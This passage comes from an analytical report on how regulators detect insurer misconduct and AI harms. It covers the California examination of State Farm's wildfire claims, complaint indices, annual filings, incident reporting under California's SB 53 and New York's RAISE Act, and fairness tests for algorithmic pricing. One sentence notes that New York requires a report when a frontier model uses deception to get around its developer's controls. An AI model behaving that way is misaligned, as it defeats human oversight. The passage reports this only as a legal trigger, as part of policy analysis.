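California's examination of State Farm began with complaints about how the company handled claims from the January 2025 fires. Survivors described long delays and repeated changes of adjuster on the same claim. On June 12, 2025, insurance commissioner Ricardo Lara ordered an examination and asked survivors to file formal complaints to strengthen it, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara Launches Investigation into State Farm Wildfire Claims* (2025). His department adopted the examination report on May 1, 2026, less than 11 months later.

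According to the California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026), the examiners drew separate random samples of 70 open claims, 70 closed claims and 70 claims for smoke and ash damage, plus ten claims in which the customer had complained to State Farm directly. They cited 398 violations. The department's *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026) puts these in 114 of the 220 files, or 52%. That percentage does not apply directly to all of State Farm's roughly 11,300 residential fire claims, because the examiners took equal numbers from groups of different sizes, but it is far above 7%.

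Most of the violations were easy to recognize. In 79 instances State Farm had sent a required status letter late or not at all, and in 41 it had made out a check to the wrong people. The company accepted all of these findings and blamed the late letters on oversights by individual claim handlers. But it rejected all 21 findings that it had wrongly deducted depreciation for parts of a building such as foundations and framing. California's regulation forbids the deduction for parts that do not normally need replacing during the building's life, but it does not list those parts. The two sides disagreed about what the rule meant, so better sampling would not have settled the dispute.

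State Farm describes most of the issues as "administrative or process-related", according to California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims*, and denies any general practice of mishandling claims. That description fits a missing fraud warning better than some of the individual cases. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026), one customer waited 88 days for an investigation to begin, and another dealt with twelve claims handlers in four months.

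The department is seeking penalties and a ban of up to a year on new policies. The Associated Press (2026) put the maximum penalty at about $4 million, if the violations were willful. S&P Global reported that a judge was supposed to hear the case within 30 days of the order, but the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted that it still had no hearing date in June.

The examination recovered $41,914.90 for policyholders in the sampled files. By December 2026, the department's reviews of individual complaints had brought survivors more than $395 million in additional payments, according to Claims Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Warns Insurers Over LA Wildfire Lawsuit Deadlines* (2026). This is not a fair comparison, because the larger figure covers every insurer and the examiners used the sample to gather evidence. But customers whose files were not sampled have so far gained little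 from the examination unless they complained. A survivors' group has petitioned for a systematic review of closed claims.

Los Angeles County ran its own investigation of State Farm and sued the company in August 2026. The county says State Farm did not cooperate with its document requests (Insurance Business, *Los Angeles County hits State Farm with lawsuit over wildfire claims handling*, 2026). By contrast, the department that licenses State Farm had the claim files and the company's guidelines within months. If the county's account is correct, this difference supports premise 1.

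### Duplicated examinations, and gaps between them

The GAO reviewed the states' conduct regulation in September 2003, the month the joint Unum examination began. It found that few states had a formal program for analyzing the market, that examinations varied widely from state to state, and that states did not apply the NAIC's Handbook consistently. States also lacked common standards for training examiners, which made them reluctant to rely on each other's work, so several states might examine the same insurer while other insurers went unexamined.

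The NAIC has since set up a working group through which states coordinate action against insurers that operate nationally. The GAO examined the subject again in 2009 and reported progress but also remaining challenges. In 2013 the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that monitors the industry, was still recommending that states require examiners to follow the Handbook.

Outsiders have trouble measuring how well examinations work. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz argued in *Transparently Opaque* (2014) that state regulators disclose too little about how individual insurers treat their customers. Outsiders also can't estimate a failure rate from the cases in this section, because those cases became public only after somebody had found the problem.

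Regulators can reply that joint and targeted examinations have met the GAO's criticisms, and on duplication they have a good case. UnumProvident, which had complained that as many as 14 states were examining it at once, ended up with one main examination and one main settlement. Six states led the death-benefit examinations on behalf of the rest. But J. Bruce Ferguson of the ACLI, a life insurers' trade group, still complained of a "patchwork quilt" of laws, interpretations and settlements that most insurers could hardly put into practice, in a letter quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Consistency With Unclaimed Death Benefits Is 'Long Overdue'*.

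The reply is weaker on detection, because a targeted examination can begin only after something has pointed to a problem. Examiners were alerted to the death benefits problem by the controller's audits, to Unum by lawsuits and complaints, and to State Farm by complaints. Maine's broad examination of Unum missed the problem even though a consultant had already raised concerns about the company Unum was merging with. For PxDx and nH Predict, the most telling evidence was a pattern across thousands of decisions, such as the seconds a doctor spent on each denial or the gap between predicted and actual lengths of stay. An examiner could calculate such figures for any insurer without waiting for a complaint, if the insurer records the data and the examiner thinks to ask for it.

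## Complaint counts and company filings as warning signals

Insurance departments get routine warnings from customer complaints and the figures insurers file every year, without depending on a journalist or a lawsuit. Premise 3 assumes that these sources point to the right firms. They do so fairly well when the insurer is large and its customers know that something has gone wrong, as survivors of the Los Angeles fires did, but customers are less likely to know when a model causes the harm.

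### How a complaint becomes data

When a customer complains to the state's insurance department, the department asks the insurer for a response, decides the matter and closes the case. States usually send closed cases to the NAIC's Complaints Database System every month, according to the NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization (D) Working Group* (2026).

Each complaint record has codes for the type of coverage, the reason and the outcome. The reasons in the NAIC's guide to the database include claim delays, redlining, credit reports and unfair discrimination, but none refers to automated decisions. A complaint about an algorithm's repair estimate would probably get the same code as a complaint about an adjuster's estimate, "unsatisfactory settlement offer". Examiners would have to ask the insurer which complaints AI had caused, as the NAIC's new questionnaire does.

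The department also decides whether the complaint is "confirmed". It confirms a complaint if the company broke an insurance law or a term of the policy, or if the complaint and the company's reply together show that the company was in error. Complaints that end in a fine, a reopened claim or a compromise count as confirmed, but those the department closes as a question of fact do not. If a customer suspects that a model scored her unfairly but cannot see the score or the model, her complaint could easily go unconfirmed.

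States seem to apply complaint codes unevenly. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 284-37-050*, an insurer sees the coverage and reason codes before they go to the NAIC and can object to them. In other states, insurers may not learn whether a complaint against them was confirmed. In May 2026, the NAIC's working group asked insurers which coding criteria it should standardize. Some states don't report fully, so the NAIC tells regulators to use the data only as an indicator.

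### The complaint index

To compare companies of different sizes, regulators calculate a complaint index, which is an insurer's share of complaints divided by its share of premium. Suppose an insurer collects 2% of a state's car insurance premium and receives 3% of the complaints. Its index is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The market average is 1.0, so this insurer receives 50% more complaints than average for its size.

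For a small company, the complaint index is mostly noise. An insurer that treats its customers as well as the average company does might be small enough to expect two complaints a year. If complaints arrive independently, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

| Complaints in the year | Complaint index | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% |
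| 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 4 or more | 2.0 or more | 14% |

An average insurer that expects two complaints a year has about a one in three chance of a complaint index of 1.5 or higher. Among 50 such insurers, about seven would score 2.0 or more in a given year with nothing wrong. An insurer of the same size that generates complaints at twice the average rate expects four a year, but has a 24% chance of receiving two or fewer and scoring no worse than the market. By contrast, an average insurer that expects 200 complaints has practically no chance of reaching 1.5 by luck.

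The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Health Complaint Index 2025* gives AAA Life an index of 36.65 because of a single complaint on $1.4 million of premium, while Anthem, with 51 complaints on $3.15 billion, has an index of 0.83. AAA Life also had one complaint in the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Life Companies 2025*, but its index there is zero because Oregon counts only confirmed complaints and hadn't confirmed that one.

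The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance steadies its complaint index by pooling three years of complaints. The small insurer in the example would then expect six complaints, and its chance of reaching an index of 1.5 by luck would fall from 32% to 15%. But pooling also delays the warning, because if an insurer replaced its claims model six months ago, most of the complaints in the index would concern the old model.

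Because the index is relative, it also misses faults that insurers share. If every car insurer in a state bought the same faulty repair-estimating model and complaints doubled across the market, every company's index would stay the same. To see the increase, a regulator would have to look at the raw counts, which the NAIC's database can show month by month for the past three years.

### What insurers file each year

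Unlike complaints, which come from customers, the Market Conduct Annual Statement comes from the insurers themselves. The NAIC developed it in 2002, and it now covers 13 kinds of insurance, from homeowners to pet. Insurers report separately for each state how many claims they opened, paid and closed without payment, how long the claims took, how many policies they canceled, and how many complaints and lawsuits they received. Two named people at each company must attest that the figures are accurate.

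Analysts turn these counts into ratios and look for outliers. If an insurer closes 10,000 car claims in a year and pays nothing on 3,500 of them, its ratio of claims closed without payment is 35%. That figure means little until the analyst compares it with other insurers' ratios in the state. The auto form counts claims below the customer's deductible separately, so the analyst can account for one innocent reason for not paying.

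A scorecard for 2017 from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance contains a clear outlier. Insurers in that market canceled about 2% of new policies within 60 days. Of the 117 companies, 112 canceled 10% or fewer, but one canceled between 30% and 40%. An analyst would want to ask that company why, though it may have had a good explanation.

Regulators screen companies in stages before any examination. A scoring tool first ranks them on their complaints, finances, past regulatory actions and examination history. Analysts then use the NAIC's databases to review the outliers. If a company still seems unusual, they look more deeply to find the cause and extent of the problem.

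The forms have begun to ask about automated decisions, though not evenly.

| Form | What it captures about automation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | Claims handled with and without people; names of vendors that supply data and algorithms | Amounts paid; complaints about automated claims |
| Life | Applications, policies issued and premium where AI was used in underwriting | Complaints and death claims for those policies |
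| Health | Nothing specific | Whether software or a person decided a denial |

The NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026) defines a digital claim as one that the insurer settled without human intervention and that the customer accepted without adjustment. If a person had to step in, the claim is a hybrid. An unusually high share of hybrids could therefore warn a regulator that customers or staff often reject the algorithm's offers. But a claim still counts as digital if the customer accepts too little, and the form doesn't record how much anyone received. The definitions may also have a gap. If an algorithm refuses a claim, no employee looks at it and the customer gives up, then the customer has accepted nothing and no person has taken part. On a literal reading, that claim is neither digital nor hybrid, and the insurer would report it as non-digital.

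For life insurance, the form separates accelerated underwriting, in which an insurer uses AI to assess applicants quickly, often without a medical examination. Under the NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Life & Annuities Data Call & Definitions* (2025), a policy falls in this category only if the AI used non-medical data from third parties, such as credit reports, driving records or social media. AI that relies entirely on medical records and the application doesn't count. An analyst can compare the share of applications that become policies under accelerated and ordinary underwriting, which is a reasonable first check on whether the model turns away more people.

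The NAIC's *Health Market Conduct Annual Statement Data Call & Definitions* (2025) collects data on denials by reason, prior authorizations, and how many decisions insurers upheld or overturned on review. Its schedules contain no question about automation, even though most health insurers use AI.

Regulators took years to agree on the auto and life questions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Accelerated Underwriting Data Reporting Pushed To 2024* reports that regulators missed their own deadline for settling the definitions. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, said the delay left insurers unaccountable for their use of "black box algorithms". Even now, insurers have until April 30, 2027 to file their auto figures for 2026, so a model that began underpaying claims in January 2026 could run for more than a year before any sign of it reached a regulator.

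### Harm that nobody reports

People can complain about a model only if they know something went wrong. An applicant who gets a high quote usually can't tell whether a model produced it, or what the company quoted someone similar. A driver may take a low repair offer because it looks official. Even people who know the company has refused them may decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble, and there are figures for health insurance on how many people decide this.

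*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research group KFF, analyzes data that insurers must report to the federal government about plans on HealthCare.gov, where people buy their own coverage. These insurers denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Patients appealed 262,982 of the denials, about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld their decision in 66% of the appeals. The true number of appeals is somewhat higher because the data omit insurers that had left the marketplace by 2026 and the government withholds counts below ten.

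Some of the other denials harmed no one. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. Some patients received payment later under a new claim. But people also seem not to appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers thought they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

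Data from Medicare Advantage, which mainly serves older people, give a clearer sign of the problems that go unreported when patients don't appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all the insurers in the program. They fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, which are for treatment the patient has not yet received. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

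The 80.7% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends in a missing document. The insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody tested the 88.5% that weren't appealed. If everyone had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%. The figures also cover every denial, whether or not AI was involved, so they are evidence of how rarely people object, not of how often AI errs.

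Some groups are also more likely to object than others, which distorts comparisons between companies. KFF found that 34% of marketplace customers knew about outside appeals, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. If the same holds for complaints, an insurer whose customers know little about their rights will have a misleadingly low complaint index.

### What rates reveal without a complaint

A regulator can reply that denials show up in the company's figures even if nobody complains. Suppose an insurer handles a million claims a year and a new model raises its denial rate from 15% to 18%. At three appeals per thousand denials, the 30,000 additional denials would produce only about 90 more appeals, which an analyst might overlook, but the increase in the denial rate is far too large to be chance. The Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital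 stay doubled in two years. A department with the same figures could have asked why without waiting for a patient to complain.

This is a good reply, and it suits AI better than complaints do, because an analyst can often compare the date of a model change with the change in the rate. But denial rates can mislead when companies receive different numbers of requests per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance both denied about 13 Medicare Advantage requests for every 100 members. UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8% and Elevance's was only 4.2%, because Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one.

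A denial rate also won't reveal a model that refuses the same number of people as before, but the wrong ones. The reversal rate might, if enough of those people appeal. It ranges from 51.0% of appeals at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and a sudden rise at one company would be worth investigating. However, an insurer that makes appealing difficult may have few reversals to report. Since March 2026, federal rules have required many health insurers to publish their reversal rates for prior authorization, but not the number of appeals. As KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out, a published rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

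State regulators have better information because the annual statement gives them counts. But they keep the health filings confidential, and the public gets only a limited national summary. In August, the NAIC consumer representatives (2026) urged states to require more transparency from insurers, noting that appeals are rare but often lead to reversals.

Denial and reversal rates work as warning signals because the company records each denial. They are much less useful for detecting overcharging or underpayment, because an overpriced policy appears in the filings as an ordinary sale, and too small a payout for a damaged car appears as a paid claim.

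### Incident reports for AI in general

AI's nearest equivalent to a complaint database is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that reporting is voluntary and carries no incentive. More than a billion people use AI, yet *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the database held only 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

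Most of the incidents in these databases come from news coverage, which would rarely include a wrongly rejected job application. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors, warns that such databases miss whatever the press misses and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Press attention can also distort the trend in reported incidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists stop covering ordinary failures as AI becomes routine. Underreporting is probably the much larger problem, according to the paper.

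Two states have gone further by requiring some reports from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
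| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers |

The events that trigger a report are far more serious than anything an insurance customer has to allege. They include loss of control of a model that results in death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In New York, they also include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Thousands of unfair claim denials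 or loan refusals would not normally trigger a report under either law.

The public can report incidents in California too, but only critical ones, and people would need to know that a frontier model was involved. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Because the summary won't name companies, nobody outside the government could use it to compare developers.

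### A denominator for AI

Even with names, the comparison would lack a measure of how much each model is used, comparable to premium in insurance. An insurer files its premium every year, by state and line of business, so regulators can divide its complaints by its premium. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require the report to state how many people use the model or how often.

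A rising count is hard to interpret without that number. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. An auditor wants to know the last of these. If reported incidents double while use triples, and people notice and report incidents as readily as before, AI has become safer per use.

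Revenue would be a poor substitute for premium. Many people use AI for free, and a company may pay the same subscription whether it screens a hundred job applicants or a million. Researchers have found better measures for some uses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the miles self-driving cars cover in California, which companies report to the state's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, it has to estimate the number of tools in use from GitHub stars, the bookmarks programmers give to software projects, which are a much weaker guide to how many fake videos people make.

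For AI that makes decisions about people, the natural complaint rate is complaints divided by decisions. Suppose one hiring system attracts 30 complaints in a year and another attracts 10. If the first screened 3 million applicants and the second 100,000, the rates are 1 and 10 per 100,000, and the system with fewer complaints needs attention first. Employers would often have to supply the number of applicants screened, since a developer may not know which of its customers' requests were job applications.

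A regulator could ask each of those employers for a filing, modeled on the Market Conduct Annual Statement, that reports how many applicants a system screened and rejected, how often staff overruled it, and how many rejections applicants successfully challenged. The filing would also need to include the model version, so that an analyst could tell whether a change in the rates followed an update. The analyst could use the number of decisions to adjust for a system's size, but not for applicants who never learn that software rejected them. For those applicants, the regulator would have to rely on the rejection and overrule rates, which don't depend on complaints.

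## Unfair discrimination: what the law forbids and how it is tested

Filings rarely reveal overcharging, so regulators who suspect it must compare what different customers pay and decide which differences are unlawful. Premise 4 requires the rule to be clear enough for two auditors with the same evidence to agree. A rule about late payment is usually that clear, but the ban on unfair discrimination is less so because people disagree about which practices it covers.

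### Four practices in one example

Suppose a car insurer covers equal numbers of drivers from two racial groups, A and B. Low-mileage drivers each cost it $900 a year in claims, and high-mileage drivers each cost $1,400. High-mileage drivers make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B, so the average cost is $1,000 in A and $1,200 in B. Among drivers with the same mileage, race makes no difference to cost. The table shows three ways of setting prices that would each bring in enough to pay the claims.

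| Basis of the price | What drivers pay | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage | $900 if low, $1,400 if high | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Race | $1,000 in A, $1,200 in B | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Where the driver shops | $1,150 for customers of a discount store, $1,067 for others | $1,083 | $1,117 |

An insurer that prices by mileage charges each driver what similar drivers cost to insure, so prices vary with risk. The traditional standard in insurance law allows this.

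Pricing by race is the *intentional use of a protected trait*. The group averages stay the same, but a low-mileage driver in group B now pays $1,200 instead of $900. Race predicts cost for an insurer that doesn't know its customers' mileage, so inaccuracy can't be the only objection. Lawmakers who forbid the practice have decided that people should not pay more because of their race, even if the statistics support the higher price.

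Pricing by shopping habits is *proxy discrimination*. In the example, 20% of group A and 60% of group B use the discount store, and within each group its customers drive no more than anyone else. An insurer with no data on mileage or race would find that the store's customers cost $83 more on average, because a larger share of them belong to group B than of other customers. The surcharge matches the claims data and can arise without anyone at the company thinking about race.

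*Unequal outcomes* are differences between the groups' average prices, whatever the cause. The difference is $200 when the insurer prices by mileage and $33 when it prices by shopping habits. A regulator would therefore prefer the proxy, shopping habits, if it looked only at average prices, and would approve both methods if it checked only whether each surcharge matched the claims data.

### Pricing by risk, or testing outcomes

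Actuaries traditionally judge a price by the expected cost of covering the person who pays it. If two drivers cost different amounts to cover and the insurer has to charge them the same, one subsidizes the other. The cheaper driver can then leave for a competitor that charges less, and the first insurer has to raise prices for the drivers who remain. On this view, average prices may differ between groups because people's lives differ, and an insurer that charges more for long commutes did not decide who has a long commute. An examiner can check whether an insurer meets this standard by comparing its prices with its claims data.

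*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites research warning that firms may invest less in accurate models, including where better models would matter most, if they expect to be required to equalize outcomes.

Consumer advocates reply that a correlation with claims is too easy to find. An insurer with thousands of variables will find many that predict cost, some of them largely because they reveal race. They also argue that intent is the wrong thing to look for when a model chose the variables. California's insurance commissioner took up part of this argument in a June 2022 bulletin. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Algorithms, AI and Proxy Discrimination*, the bulletin warned insurers about neutral characteristics that act as proxies and result in racial bias or disparate impact. Advocates want insurers to measure outcomes first and then explain any gap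 they find.

A test of outcomes can account for risk. In 2017, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance prices in minority and White neighborhoods with similar accident costs, and reported that prices were higher in the minority neighborhoods. If the comparison was sound, those prices failed the actuaries' own standard. The industry disputed the comparison, arguing that a neighborhood's average claim costs are a poor guide to the risk each insurer covers. Much of the practical disagreement is about what to hold constant and who has to explain the difference that remains.

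### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over how it handled her claim. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the suit in March 2023. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out their allegations. In March 2022 a storm blew the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome and those of her neighbors. Wynn and a White neighbor, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day. Wynn says State Farm asked her for more documents and inspections than it asked of her neighbor, took about three months longer to handle her claim, and covered less of the repairs.

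The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest.

| What customers reported | White | Black | Chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for more material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

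They blame software that State Farm allegedly uses to sort simple claims from suspicious ones. They argue that such software can infer race from other data, and that its flags can lead to findings that reinforce them. If the company investigates Black customers more often, it will find more of the fraud they commit, and a model trained on those findings will flag more Black customers.

The actuarial standard is of little use here because there is no price to compare with expected cost. State Farm could argue that extra checks reflect a higher risk of fraud, but its fraud records would depend on whom it chose to investigate. An ordinary file review would not be enough either. An examiner reading Wynn's file alone would see a slow claim and a series of requests for documents, each of which an insurer may be entitled to make. To detect the alleged discrimination, the examiner would have to compare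 Wynn's file with the neighbor's.

Huskey and Wynn sued under the federal Fair Housing Act, alleging disparate impact. Under this theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended that effect. In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed their claims under two sections of the Act but allowed the claim under a third, which covers services connected with the sale of housing. She held that they had "plausibly allege[d] a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She also rejected State Farm's argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the case, but said she could reconsider the question as the case developed.

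No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The survey percentages in the opinion don't adjust for the type or size of the claim, and a survey of customers can't show that software caused the differences. In February 2024, a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure." His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, made the parties identify the tools before exchanging claims data. A second magistrate judge then paused the plaintiffs' subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the software firms Salesforce and Duck Creek. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began.

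An examiner could have asked for the list of tools and the claims data in the first letter. That is a considerable advantage, and it may matter more now. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, a former Biden administration official predicted that the Trump administration would not enforce civil rights law against biased AI. Even with this information, the examiner would still have to find out the customers' race and decide how large a difference in treatment to allow.

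### What Colorado and New York require

Colorado has come closest to writing a numerical test into its insurance rules. Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in July 2021, covers insurers' use of external consumer data and of algorithms and models that use it. This data includes credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023) lists the protected traits as race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.

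The statute's definition of unfair discrimination combines both approaches. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and that outcome must exceed the reasonable correlation with the insurer's losses and costs. The legislature set no numerical threshold for "disproportionately" and left the details to the insurance division.

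The division has written rules in two parts, one on governance and one on testing.

| Rule | Who it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1, on governance | Life insurers; car and health insurers since October 2025 | In force |
| Colorado's draft testing regulation, September 2023 | Life insurers | Not adopted |
| New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, July 2024 | Insurers' underwriting and pricing | Supervisory guidance |

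Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to document how they design, test, use and monitor these models. The division extended it from life insurers to car and health insurers in August 2025, and they have had to show evidence of compliance on request since July 1, 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Health insurers must also keep a person involved in coverage decisions, including prior authorizations, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

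The testing rule has stalled. The division released a draft on September 27, 2023, and took comments for a month, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). In June 2024 the ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, proposed a looser alternative. That October, the division issued a bulletin excusing life insurers from describing their quantitative testing in their next two annual reports, because it had not yet told them what tests to run. It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the exemption now also covers car and health insurers, and it lasts for each line of business until the division adopts testing rules. Five years after the law passed, Colorado insurers need written policies on testing, but the division has not adopted an official test.

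New York's approach is more flexible. Its circular letter encourages insurers to assess whether their prices and underwriting decisions have disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups, or on people who are otherwise similarly situated. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) notes that the letter prescribes no statistical method. Insurers need not collect new data on protected traits, and may rely on traits "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies". The department's proposal for the letter listed several measures an insurer might use, but Huang and Hooker note that it did not settle whether to adjust them for risk. Two insurers with identical results could therefore report different conclusions.

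### Gaps and ratios

The simplest tests compare approval rates. If an insurer approves a share *p* of White applicants and a share *q* of Black applicants, the approval-rate gap is *p* − *q* and the adverse impact ratio is *q* ÷ *p*. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The Colorado draft uses the gap instead, with a trigger of five percentage points. (Huang and Hooker describe 0.80 as a Colorado tolerance, but the draft contains no such ratio.)

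Suppose an insurer approves 80% of White applicants and 72% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap of eight percentage points exceeds Colorado's trigger. With other approval rates, an insurer could fail the four-fifths rule but stay within Colorado's trigger, or pass both tests despite a large difference.

| White approvals | Black approvals | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap | Five-point trigger | Black denials for each White denial |
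|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 0.90 | Passes | 8 points | Exceeded | 1.4 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.60 | Fails | 4 points | Not reached | 1.04 |
| 98% | 94% | 0.96 | Passes | 4 points | Not reached | 3 |

The last column compares denial rates, as if equal numbers from each group had applied. In the third row, the insurer turns down Black applicants three times as often but still passes both tests. Neither measure is wrong, but a regulator has to choose one before an auditor can report a pass or a failure.

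Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a difference of five points or more would not by itself have been a violation. A life insurer would first have checked whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the true gap were zero. If it was not, testing would have ended. If it was, and the difference was five points or more, the insurer would have had to test the individual variables in its model.

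Small insurers would often have stopped at the first step. In the 80% and 72% example, a simple comparison needs roughly 220 applicants in each group for the gap to be statistically significant. With 100 in each group, a gap of that size would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the insurer would not have to test further, even though its measured gap was well above the trigger.

Huang and Hooker propose equivalence testing instead, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic drug performs like the original. A firm passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the auditor reports insufficient information and collects more data. For the small insurer, with 100 applicants in each group, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the auditor would need more data. This seems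 the better rule for an AI audit, because a firm could not pass by supplying too few cases.

### Choosing what to hold constant

A raw gap may come from differences in age or health, so auditors usually estimate it by regression, a method for comparing people who are alike in chosen respects. For approvals, the Colorado draft specified a logistic regression:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × Hispanic + *b*₂ × Black + *b*₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + *c* × controls

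Here *p* is the chance of approval, and each racial variable is 1 for applicants in that group and 0 for everyone else. White applicants are the comparison group. The insurer then converts each *b* into a difference in percentage points. A similar regression tested the premium per $1,000 of life cover, with a trigger of 5% of the average rate.

The draft allowed only five controls: policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. It left out other medical information, so an insurer could exceed the trigger because one group of applicants had more heart disease. The ACLI's alternative gave insurers more choice of controls and outcomes. It also had them adjust for the model's own output, as Xin and colleagues describe.

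Adjusting for a model's output can hide bias in that output. Suppose a model scores applicants and the insurer approves everyone who scores above 600, which includes 80% of White applicants and 72% of Black applicants. Among people with the same score, race makes no difference to approval, so the adjusted gap is zero, even if the score is badly biased. The life insurers have a reasonable reply if the score measures risk accurately, since people with the same score would then have the same risk. But the regression assumes that accuracy, so someone has to test it separately.

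The draft's variable test was meant to find proxies for race. The insurer would regress the approval or premium on all its variables, then run the regression again with race added. If the weight on any external data source changed, the draft treated that source, and the model using it, as unfairly discriminatory, on the reasoning that a variable standing in for race loses some of its weight once race is included.

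In the discount-store example, the test works when applied to claims costs. The store's weight is $83 when the regression leaves out race and zero when it includes race. But the draft applied the test to the insurer's decisions and prices. The price in the example depends only on the store, so the weight would be $83 in both regressions and the test would miss a pure proxy. With a more complicated pricing formula, the weights would nearly always change a little, and the draft set no minimum change. The Federal Trade Commission avoided the first problem in 2007 by using claims costs when it studied whether credit scores stood in for race in car insurance.

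### Accuracy within groups, and better alternatives

Calibration within groups is the test closest to the actuarial standard. Take everyone for whom the model predicts the same cost, split them by group, and calculate:

actual claims cost ÷ predicted claims cost

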